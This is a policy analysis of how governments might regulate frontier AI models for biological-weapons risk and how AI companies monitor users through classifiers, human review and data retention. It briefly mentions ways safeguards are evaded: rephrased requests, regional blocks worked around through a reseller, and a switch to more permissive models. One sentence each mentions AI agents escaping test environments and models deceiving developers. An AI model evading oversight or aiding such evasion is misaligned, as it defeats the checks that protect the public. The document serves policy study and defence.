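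OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its deep research tool could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In July it decided to treat ChatGPT agent, which carries out multi-step tasks, as highly capable in biology, and called this a precaution. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution in May, when it launched Claude Opus 4. Outside testers had found that the model answered questions on some bioweapons topics more accurately and completely than its predecessor. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 crossed its threshold, but said it could no longer rule that out.

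Both companies acted without waiting for proof that a model could help a novice make a weapon. They added safety classifiers for biology, and Anthropic also tightened security around its model's weights.

These were responsible decisions, but no law required them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allowed the company to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A company that restricts its model may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is the main practical argument for a rule that applies to every company.

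### Seven duties a government could impose

A government could begin by requiring developers to test models for dangerous biological capabilities before release. An inspector would check whether the company tested the model it plans to sell, with any software tools it can use, and whether the testers switched off the model's refusals, which can hide its capabilities. The inspector would also check how hard the testers tried to draw out those capabilities, since a company that wants a low score can get one by asking poor questions.

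Outside evaluation means that someone other than the developer runs or repeats the tests. A regulator would look at who chose and paid the evaluator, how much access it had, and whether the company could edit its findings. An obvious candidate for evaluator is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), those agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer.

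A law can also bar companies from selling a model above a capability threshold without safeguards, such as classifiers that block dangerous biology. The regulator would confirm that the company set the threshold before seeing the model's score, and would then hire people to try to get past the safeguards, because a classifier can satisfy a written policy and still stop very little.

Incident reporting would let officials see what happens after a model is released. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting, backed by the power to investigate serious incidents. Arnold was discussing AI agents that had escaped their test environments, but the argument also applies to biology. The public knows about the five possible weapons cases that Anthropic disrupted because Anthropic chose to publish them. A regulator would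 compare a company's reports with its internal records and check that the reports arrived on time. The law would have to define near misses carefully, or companies would report either almost nothing or large numbers of harmless questions, such as students asking about anthrax.

The safeguards on a hosted model don't help if someone steals the weights and runs the model without them. To check security, a regulator could review who has access to the weights, stage a break-in, and see whether anyone notices a very large file being copied out of the company's systems. The regulator would also have to decide which attackers the company should be able to stop. Anthropic designed its 2025 measures mainly against criminals and other non-state attackers. Keeping out the best state hackers would cost far more and would probably slow the company's own researchers.

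Under licensing, a developer needs permission to release a model, or even to train one. The regulator would look at the same test results, safeguards and security, but the developer would have to show that the model is safe enough. Without licensing, a government that suspects a problem has to find the evidence and act in time. Licensing also allows a slow or hostile official to hold back a model.

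Liability would make a developer pay if its model contributed to an attack. A court, rather than a regulator, would decide whether the company had taken reasonable care, probably by comparing its precautions with those of its competitors. The victims would also have to show that the company's model made a difference, which could be hard if the attacker had used several models and a search engine.

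Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst disasters, because no company could pay for one. Righetti's figures imply a value of roughly $7 million to $8 million per death, so the average epidemic in that model, with 2.5 million deaths, would cost about $20 trillion. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. A company has no more to lose from damages of ten times its value than from damages equal to its value. A government could make developers carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect safeguards and give the regulator a certificate to check. However, insurers would cap their cover far below the possible losses.

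### What the law requires in December 2026

| Measure | Does it bind developers? | Does it cover biological risk? | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | No | No | Developers that volunteer models with advanced cyber capabilities |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No | Yes, by name | The six companies that signed |
| California's frontier AI law | Yes, since January 2026 | Yes, for mass-casualty harm | Developers of the very largest models |
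| New York's RAISE Act | Not until January 2027 | Yes, in similar terms | Developers of the very largest models |
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines possible since August 2026 | Yes, as a systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models offered in the EU |

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually capable at hacking. The order directs agencies to measure models' cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark. If the National Security Agency decides that a model is advanced enough, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

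The order never mentions biology, so it does not direct officials to test models for biological risk. Officials may still see most of the models that worry biosecurity experts, because the strongest general-purpose models tend to be good at both hacking and biology. But the arrangement would not cover a specialised model that designs viruses, because it would have no cyber capabilities to measure.

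The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, does name biosecurity. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. They agreed to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including biological, chemical and cyber risks.
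2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord is more specific than the 2023 promises, but it creates no legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". The companies still have to agree on the standards an auditor would apply. Basu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the accord as only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The text leaves open whether the measures will become law, so it could support either view.

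California's law sets binding requirements that cover biological risk. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These risks include a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

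California's law makes a company's own promises enforceable. It doesn't set a level of biological capability at which a developer must hold back a model, so a company can reduce its obligations by promising less. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but the law defines these mainly as incidents that have already caused harm or in which a model deceives its developer. Anthropic probably would not have had to report the five cases it disrupted. New York's law will add a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The federal government may also challenge both laws, since Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to contest state AI laws in court.

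The strictest binding rules are in the European Union's AI Act. It requires the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights, wherever the company is based. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Companies can sign an accompanying code of practice to show that they comply, and the code requires them to assess biological risk for each of these models. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Even under these rules, developers propose their own thresholds for acceptable risk, and the Commission's staff must decide whether to challenge them.

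### Whether the June order created a licensing system

The executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says that the administration couldn't lawfully have created such a system without relying on an existing law or getting a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt.

Later events made the order look less voluntary. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and the company had to withdraw them. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute in New York, called the action a chaotic ban on foreign users. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios did not report until July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

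The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because a company that has seen a competitor lose its main product will treat a request as an order. The think tank leans left, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

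Both sides of the dispute are partly right, because the order gives no official the legal power to refuse a licence, but the companies have behaved as though someone had it. This is close to the worst arrangement for biosecurity, since developers can't prepare for a biological standard if they don't know whether there is one. The government finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but hadn't published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covered. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary, but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases.

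The episode also showed that the US government can stop a model without a new law. It could presumably use export controls the same way against a model that was dangerous in biology, but only as an emergency measure, with no agreed test and perhaps after thousands of people had already used the model.

### Proposals for going further

Inglesby, the Johns Hopkins public health researcher, argues that voluntary efforts are not enough and that the government should review the most powerful models for national-security risks. Only a few models would qualify for review, so most AI products would not be affected.

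Government reviewers would be a useful addition to private auditors for this work because some officials can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons programmes, which most company staff and academics can't see. Officials also don't lose sales if a release is late. But good reviews depend on skilled reviewers, and governments have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

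Other people with government experience agree that current arrangements are too weak. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) calls for clear triggers for action in addition to voluntary safeguards. After Anthropic's September misuse report, Representative Greg Casar complained that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026). Casar also wants to ban "superintelligent" AI, a much broader measure than most biosecurity experts propose.

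CSIS focuses on building the government's ability to test AI models. It wants Congress to properly fund NIST and CAISI, whose budgets the administration had proposed cutting. It also wants CAISI to lead tests of advanced biological models, including non-commercial ones, with help from other agencies and from AI safety institutes abroad. These proposals are modest, but any stricter rule would depend on them, because a regulator without skilled testers would have to accept whatever a company said about its models.

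*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats AI rules as one part of a larger programme. It covers general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis under prevention, and has separate chapters on detection, attribution and response. The title refers to the idea that an attacker has less to gain from targeting a country that can contain an outbreak quickly. The paper also covers legislation, liability and the Defense Production Act, which gives the president certain powers over private industry. The Biden administration used that act in 2023 to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests, under an order that Trump later cancelled. A future president might therefore be able to demand test results without waiting for Congress, but a licensing system would need a new law.

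On September 23, Dario Amodei urged the UN Security Council to begin with limited deals and suggested prohibiting the use of AI for biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). France had convened the meeting, the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

The Biological Weapons Convention already bans biological weapons however they are made, so a new agreement could add more by telling governments what to require of AI developers than by repeating the ban. There is a precedent in UN Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, which requires every state to have laws against terrorists and other non-state groups acquiring such weapons. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to make its developers test for biological risk. Like the convention, it couldn't catch a state that cheated, and Russia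 could veto it. American support is also doubtful. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump had turned down joint safety work with Beijing.

### From a test score to a required action

A law might bar companies from releasing a model that gives people substantial help in planning a biological attack unless the model has strong safeguards against such misuse. To enforce it, the regulator would need a test, a passing score and a rule for interpreting the results.

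CSIS describes a trial from early 2025 that shows why it is hard to decide what to require of AI developers. Anthropic asked people to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet to help them complete a task on planning and acquiring a biological weapon. It treated a score of 80% as the threshold at which a model substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse. One Anthropic employee scored 91%, but the average score was below 80%.

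To see what a regulator would do with such a result, imagine that ten people took part and scored 91 (the only real score here), 86, 82, 77, 74, 72, 68, 64, 60 and 56. Their average is 73%. With so few people, the average for all similar users could plausibly be from about 65% to 81%.

| When the law requires strong safeguards | Result of this trial | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| The average score reaches 80% | It is 73% | Nothing extra, though it must test the next model |
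| Anyone scores 80% or more | Three people do | Add strong safeguards before release |
| The company can't show that the true average is below 80% | It could be as high as 81% | Add strong safeguards before release |

The same ten scores allow the release under one wording and block it under the other two. Choosing among the three wordings means judging which mistake is worse, and further testing of the model can't settle that.

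The wording of the rule also affects how companies test. If a single high score triggers the rule, a company can make that less likely by testing fewer people. If the company must instead show that the true average is below 80%, it has a reason to run a bigger trial, because testing fewer people widens the range of plausible averages and makes the rule harder to satisfy. The third version is therefore the best of these for a regulator that can't supervise every test. Anthropic followed similar logic with Opus 4, adding safeguards when it could no longer rule out that they were needed.

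Designing the test also requires judgement. Someone has to decide whether to test novices or biologists, who will score higher, and what to compare their scores with. If people with only the internet averaged 68%, the model in this example would have added just five points, and the regulator might reasonably conclude that the task was too easy. The marking scheme matters too, because a plan can earn 90% of the marks and still contain one error that would make it fail.

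Once the rule applies, the regulator has to decide what counts as a strong safeguard. It might require that paid outsiders fail to get past the classifiers in a set number of hours, that an inspector approve the security of the weights, and that only vetted scientists use the unrestricted version of the model. The regulator also has to use judgement in setting the number of hours, and no number of failed attempts can prove that a determined attacker would fail too.

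The consequences of an error depend on how a company releases its model. If the company hosts the model, it can loosen a safeguard that proves unnecessary, though biologists will have some questions blocked until it does. It can also add protection within days if the model needs more, though some harm may already have happened. The company can't make either change once it has released the weights. A government could therefore apply the third wording to every open-weight release, and use the average for hosted models as long as it retests them often.

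### Objections and replies

Critics of threshold rules say that capability tests predict attacks poorly, and the evidence supports them. Models that beat virologists on written questions gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory in 2025. But governments regulate other rare dangers without being able to predict individual disasters, and the tests only have to identify which models deserve more caution. It is easier to measure whether a safeguard blocks a dangerous request than whether the answer would have helped someone build a weapon, so a regulator that doubts its capability tests can put more effort into checking safeguards.

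Rules written for large companies also miss most developers of biological models. California's threshold is 10^26 training operations and Europe's is 10^25. The developers of ESM3, the protein model that some want the EU to regulate, reported using about 10^24. The European law also exempts models built only for scientific research. These gaps are serious because a small model trained on the right data could be more dangerous in biology than a chatbot a hundred times its size. CSIS notes that the Evo models are among the few biological design tools with any safeguards.

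Lowering the threshold for all models would cover many harmless ones. The 2023 Biden order instead set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. That threshold still measures computing power, while the concern is a model's training data and what it can do, so a regulator might use it only to decide which models to examine. A university laboratory couldn't afford the compliance staff of a company like OpenAI, but if CAISI did the testing, as CSIS proposes, the government would pay for most of it.

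The objection that foreign and open-weight models will escape these requirements is harder to answer. CSIS cites tests in which R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, produced harmful content more readily than its Western counterparts. Amodei said Anthropic's evaluation had found that R1 had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against generating information critical to making biological weapons. An attacker who can download such a model has no reason to try to get past Claude's safeguards.

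American law makes this harder to fix. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. The First Amendment may be another obstacle. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections regardless. That would probably mean published criteria, quick decisions and a right to go to court, which the current secret framework doesn't offer.

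Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still reduce these risks if officials apply them at the right points. The EU's requirements for models with systemic risk also apply to open-weight models, including Chinese ones offered in Europe, but fining a developer won't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

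Supporters of regulation can also reply that a rule can be useful even if it works only for a time. If the most capable models come from a few companies that a government can regulate, strong safeguards on those models keep attackers from getting help until equivalent models are available elsewhere. The delay is worth having only if governments use it to strengthen defences that work whichever model an attacker uses. Otherwise, the rules will mostly have inconvenienced honest users, as critics argue.

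Heavy rules could also slow medicine. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that licensing could protect established companies from new competitors, and blames European technology rules for delayed products and lost investment. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-intelligence company RANE, says the June restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. It also quotes OpenAI, which complied with the government's request but said it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

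The worry about competition is reasonable, because a large company can afford a compliance department and a new drug-discovery firm may not be able to. That is a reason to apply the rules only to models with dangerous capabilities. The direct delay to medicine is easier to exaggerate. OpenAI got approval to launch GPT-5.6 broadly 12 days after its limited release, while a drug takes years to develop. Blocks on professional biology questions last much longer, but companies have imposed those voluntarily, and a law could require them to decide applications for trusted access by a deadline.

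## Deciding how far to monitor people who use AI for biology

Most of the rules for AI developers apply before a company releases a model. After release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can also monitor how people use it. Monitoring can catch misuse that an identity check misses, but it also gives a private company access to the unpublished ideas of many people who have done nothing wrong. The leading companies already monitor their users, so the open questions are how much data they should store, who may read it, and how much suspicion justifies a ban or a report to a government.

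### From a flag to a ban

Companies differ in the details, but a full investigation goes roughly like this:

1. A safety classifier reads each request and answer, and flags or blocks those that look dangerous.
2. Software combines the flags with information about the account, such as its country, its institution, its links to accounts the company has already banned, and its requests over time.
3. An investigator reads the flagged conversations and finds out what they can about the project and the institution.
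4. The company decides whether to leave the account alone, restrict it or ban it.
5. If the case looks serious, the company tells other AI companies or a government.

The classifier is a small AI model. Anthropic writes rules describing which biology content to block and which to allow, then trains the classifier on examples based on those rules. The company launched Fable 5 with a broad classifier because refining it first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In an unsigned test on the site seconds0, the launch classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology. The test was small and predates Anthropic's August update.

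A company can also restrict suspicious users without banning them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This is gentler than a ban and easier to reverse. But a virologist flagged by mistake will get worse answers than a colleague, and may not know why.

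### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report is the fullest public account of what monitoring has found. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish evidence that people might be using its products to develop biological weapons. In all five cases it describes, scientists had used Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it.

| Subject | Purpose of the work | Institutional setting | What Anthropic saw | What it did |
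|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Grant application for gain-of-function research | Apparently civilian researchers, with the work planned at a military institute | Requests that its classifier blocked, and later some editing of research documents | Banned the accounts and told affected AI companies and government authorities |
| H5 bird flu | Study of how the virus adapts to mammals and causes severe disease | A credible institution that probably had samples of the virus | Thousands of messages over several weeks about planning, data analysis and writing | Banned the user |
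| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox | Grant application on how the viruses evade immunity, focused on weakening them | A state-linked infectious disease laboratory | Claude Opus 5 drafting the whole application in about an hour | Banned the account, which more than a dozen unrelated customers were using |
| Venom peptides | Catalogue and design system for painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs | A state-supported research programme | Work that could also yield paralysing agents | Banned the account for use from a blocked region |
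| Redesigned toxins | Several projects, presented mostly as medical | A national public research programme | Progress reports that the user wanted kept vague about which toxins and proteins were involved | Banned the account for use from a blocked region |

(Some press accounts call the bird flu virus H5N1, but Anthropic identifies it only as H5.)

The chikungunya case illustrates the steps of an investigation. In May 2026 the classifier blocked a request for help with the grant application. Anthropic's investigators looked further because the application mentioned a military research institute. They found an unauthorised service that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same research, which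 Anthropic took as a sign that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

The classifier didn't block the orthopoxvirus application and barely interfered with the venom and toxin projects. Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from recreating known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these projects involved specialists working on weakened viruses or new molecules. A classifier strict enough to stop the venom project would also stop a lot of ordinary drug discovery. For example, captopril, a common treatment for high blood pressure, came from research on a snake venom that sharply lowers blood pressure.

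Anthropic picked these five cases because they were notable, so they are weak evidence about typical use. The company also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, overstates this finding by describing all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity. Anthropic hasn't said how many it found concerning.

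### How experts read the cases

Andrew Weber and Susan Monarez reviewed the report before Anthropic published it, and both were alarmed. Weber, the former Pentagon official who wants access limited to trusted researchers, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly ran the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, saw the report as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

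Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was much more cautious. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes him as saying that the pathogens already circulate in parts of the world and threaten public health, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". A military affiliation doesn't prove much either, since the US military also studies infectious diseases that could affect its troops. Koblentz thought it would be a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. Another expert in AI and biosecurity, who asked Gounder for anonymity, said the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting round a regional block to use the same tools as their American and European counterparts.

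To judge whether the work belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know more about:

- the researcher's publications and scientific interests
- the institution and its affiliations
- the source of the funding
- any other evidence that the country has an active biological weapons programme

Anthropic probably knows some of this, but it withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, so readers of its report have to take its suspicions largely on trust. The company had a good reason to withhold them, because it doesn't accuse the scientists of intending harm and naming them could put them in danger.

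On the published evidence, Koblentz's reading is the stronger one. Weber's description depends on facts about intent that Anthropic says it doesn't have. Monarez is right that the use was covert, but that reveals little about intent, because Anthropic blocks whole countries. Every scientist in those countries who uses Claude has to hide where they are, whether they are working on a weapon or a vaccine. Koblentz accepts that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but says it can also come from scientists wanting the best tools for their careers. The 30-day search also supports Koblentz's reading, since most of the research was ordinary even among users linked to institutions that Anthropic already distrusts.

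The request to keep the toxin reports vague is harder to explain innocently, because those reports were for the national programme and the regional block was no reason to disguise their contents. The request could still reflect commercial caution or habitual official secrecy.

Weber is already sure that several states have weapons programmes, so gain-of-function research at a military institute looks to him like part of one. Koblentz starts from the fact that many laboratories study the same viruses for health reasons. Better classifiers won't settle their disagreement, because it depends mostly on what governments know about particular institutions.

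Even a complete record of a scientist's conversations might not reveal what the work is for, because the scientist may not know. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science. An AI company reading those researchers' messages would have found sincere descriptions of peaceful work. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director before he defected to the United States, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only after a promotion.

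### Why most alarms are false

Dangerous use of AI for biology is rare, so even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms. In an invented example, a company handles 1,000,000 biology conversations in a month, and 10 of them are dangerous. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 10 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one in a thousand flagged conversations is dangerous.

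Human reviewers then have to find the 10 dangerous conversations among the 10,000. If each conversation takes 15 minutes to read, this takes about 2,500 hours, or a month's work for 20 people. The reviewers need to know enough virology to tell a vaccine project from a dangerous one. Suppose they do this very well, clearing 99% of the harmless conversations and recognising 90% of the dangerous ones. Investigators then check the account and institution behind each remaining conversation, clearing 90% of the remaining harmless ones and recognising 90% of the remaining dangerous ones.

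| Stage | Dangerous conversations remaining | Harmless conversations remaining |
|---|---|---|
| All biology conversations | 10 | 999,990 |
| After the classifier | about 10 | about 10,000 |
| After specialists read them | about 9 | about 100 |
| After a check of the account and institution | about 8 | about 10 |

More than half of the remaining conversations are still harmless, so a company that banned all 18 users would be wrong in most cases. It would also have missed two of the dangerous conversations.

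Real results would probably be worse, because the example assumes that the stages make independent mistakes. The classifier, the reader and the investigator could all flag a legitimate bird flu project at a foreign military institute for the same reasons, so the later checks would be less likely to correct earlier mistakes.

Companies tend to publish only half of the information needed for this calculation. CADE Project's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks* reports that a monitor for the older o3 and o4-mini models blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests, close to the 99% in the example. But that figure doesn't measure false alarms, which determine how much work the reviewers have. OpenAI also acknowledged that the test didn't account for people who rephrased a request and tried again, and said it relied partly on human monitoring to deal with them.

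The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. If the classifier only blocks an answer or passes the question to a less capable model, the false alarm annoys an honest user, but nobody has to read the conversation. A false alarm that starts an investigation takes up a specialist's time and puts a scientist under suspicion. Companies can therefore block fairly broadly, but they should require much stronger evidence before someone reads a user's conversation.

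A company can get stronger evidence by looking at a user's conversations together. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, so the company had many chances to notice the project. But honest virologists also have many conversations, and at the invented error rate of 1%, one who has 200 harmless conversations a year has about an 87% chance of being flagged at least once. A single flag is therefore almost worthless as evidence about a virologist. A pattern that is unusual even for virologists is more useful, but a company can find one only if it keeps the conversations.

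### Stored data and confidential research

Before June 2026, many businesses used Anthropic's models under zero data retention, meaning that the provider discarded each request and answer after processing it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this for the company's strongest models, including Fable and Mythos. Anthropic now keeps conversations with these models for 30 days because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, the weapons section of its misuse report describes a Russian buyer who used Claude to procure goods with both military and civilian uses. Each price enquiry or supplier search looked mundane by itself.

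The policy limits who can read the stored conversations. Anthropic's employees can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read those that the company's automated systems flag, and each time they do, the system makes a record that they can't alter. After 30 days Anthropic deletes everything except flagged conversations and anything the law requires it to keep.

Many customers still objected. Banks, law firms and drug companies often have legal duties that restrict who may see their information, and they must account for every outside firm that holds it. Biologists also have unpublished results, possible patents and patients' data to protect. The misuse report may not have reassured them, because in it Anthropic publicly described scientists' unpublished grant applications and research plans. Anthropic removed the names and had serious reasons for publishing, but an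 honest researcher who triggers an investigation might reasonably worry that their own unpublished work would be described too.

In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a different approach called Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for patterns across conversations but OpenAI's staff never see them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule. The difference narrowed in September, when Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system, designed with more than 100 businesses, that also lets businesses keep their own data.

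| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the conversations | Anthropic or the cloud company that supplies the model | The customer, or OpenAI in a form only the customer can decrypt | The customer, if it chooses |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer |
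| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer in full, while OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity | The customer |

Sending alerts to the customer works well when someone has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the customer can't or won't investigate. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. A large bank already employs people to do this, but a small biotechnology company may not. If the organisation itself is misusing the AI, the alerts go to the people responsible.

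OpenAI's version is better suited to biosecurity because the company learns enough to restrict or ban a customer that ignores a serious alert. But OpenAI would have to decide without reading the research, and even Anthropic, which could read it, couldn't tell what the scientists intended. The customer can appeal and may share the conversations to clear its name, but an honest laboratory with a duty of confidentiality might be unable to share them.

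Even under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the classifier's results. In its announcement of the new system, the company doesn't explain when it would step in if a customer failed to act on a serious biological alert. Biosecurity officials should ask about this before they rely on the system.

There are two other gaps. The 30-day rule covers only the strongest models, but the scientists in the five cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which businesses can still use without data retention. And when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1, it let eligible business customers use that model without retention until the new system was ready, even though the company has called retention necessary for offering advanced biological help safely. This exception probably adds little risk because Fable passes life-science research questions to an Opus model, but it would add more for a model that answered them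 itself.

A reasonable policy would base the storage of users' conversations on how advanced the help they receive is. A company that gives vetted biologists its most advanced assistance could make 30 days of storage a condition of trusted access, and could send serious alerts to someone outside the laboratory. For students and for businesses with no interest in virology, automatic blocking provides most of the protection, so there is much less reason to keep what they write.

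### Where the users go next

Monitoring can push people towards models with weaker abilities or weaker safeguards, and the two have very different effects. The bird flu researcher ended up using Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones block this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the models' help was mostly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. The safeguards limited Claude's contribution, though they didn't stop the project.

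In the chikungunya case, the service began using other companies' more permissive models for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Gounder notes that Anthropic didn't say which models these were or whether they answered. If they did, the block barely hindered the researchers, and Anthropic could no longer see their questions.

Other cases in the same report show that a ban can do little once people have what they need. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software had already built simulation tools that work without Claude. A surveillance system that Claude helped build for Mali's intelligence service runs on the agency's own computers, so closing the developer's account didn't shut it down. When people download an open-weight biological model, no provider monitors how they use it.

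Each company sees only its own traffic, so a research project that uses three companies' models may look unremarkable to all three. If one company bans a user, the others get no warning unless it tells them. The five cases are only what one company noticed among its own users, so they can't show how common such work is. Other companies' models may be used for it too, even though those companies haven't reported similar cases.

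Monitoring is still useful despite these limits, because many people with bad intentions are less persistent than a commercial reseller with paying customers, and some will give up or make a mistake. But the limits also mean that one company gains less and less from making its own monitoring stricter while its competitors do nothing. Past a certain point, stricter monitoring mostly drives biologists, whether well-intentioned or not, to AI tools that nobody monitors.

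### Private companies as judges

Anthropic banned the users in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from a blocked region. It could prove this, so it didn't have to decide whether they were making weapons. But it described the bans in a report on biological misuse, and news stories presented them as possible weapons plots that had been stopped. As far as the report shows, the scientists had no chance to give their side before publication. An appeal wouldn't have restored their access, because the regional ban applied whatever their research was for.

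Losing an account is a fairly mild penalty, and companies are entitled to choose their customers. A report to a government is more serious because it could affect a scientist's visa, funding or safety, and the scientist might never learn of it. Anthropic withheld names from the public because exposure could harm the people involved. The same concern applies when a company gives names to officials, although officials can also investigate properly and clear people.

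Supporters of monitoring can reply that governments badly need this information. Anthropic argues that AI companies now see threats that governments and international bodies can't, partly because researchers unintentionally reveal secrets in their conversations. It thinks early warnings could give governments time for diplomacy or, in extreme cases, police action. Early warning is an advantage, but monitoring also makes an American company a source of intelligence on foreign laboratories. Foreign scientists can read Anthropic's report, and the most careful of them, including any who work on weapons, will probably stop telling Claude anything useful.

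### Sharing warnings and checking decisions

Inglesby praised Anthropic for catching these cases and publishing what it found. Arnold of LawAI wants a legal duty to report serious incidents, which would make such disclosures depend less on a company's goodwill.

Confidentiality agreements already have exceptions when the harm is serious enough. The law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse images to the authorities, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for a person to review even when a customer has zero data retention. Biological misuse is harder to recognise, because a reviewer can usually identify an abuse image by looking at it, while a grant application for work on chikungunya can be entirely innocent.

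A legal duty to report should therefore begin only after a person has investigated the classifier's flag. In the invented example, reporting every flag would send a government about 10,000 names a month to find 10 dangerous conversations. Reporting only the cases that remained after investigation would send 18 names.

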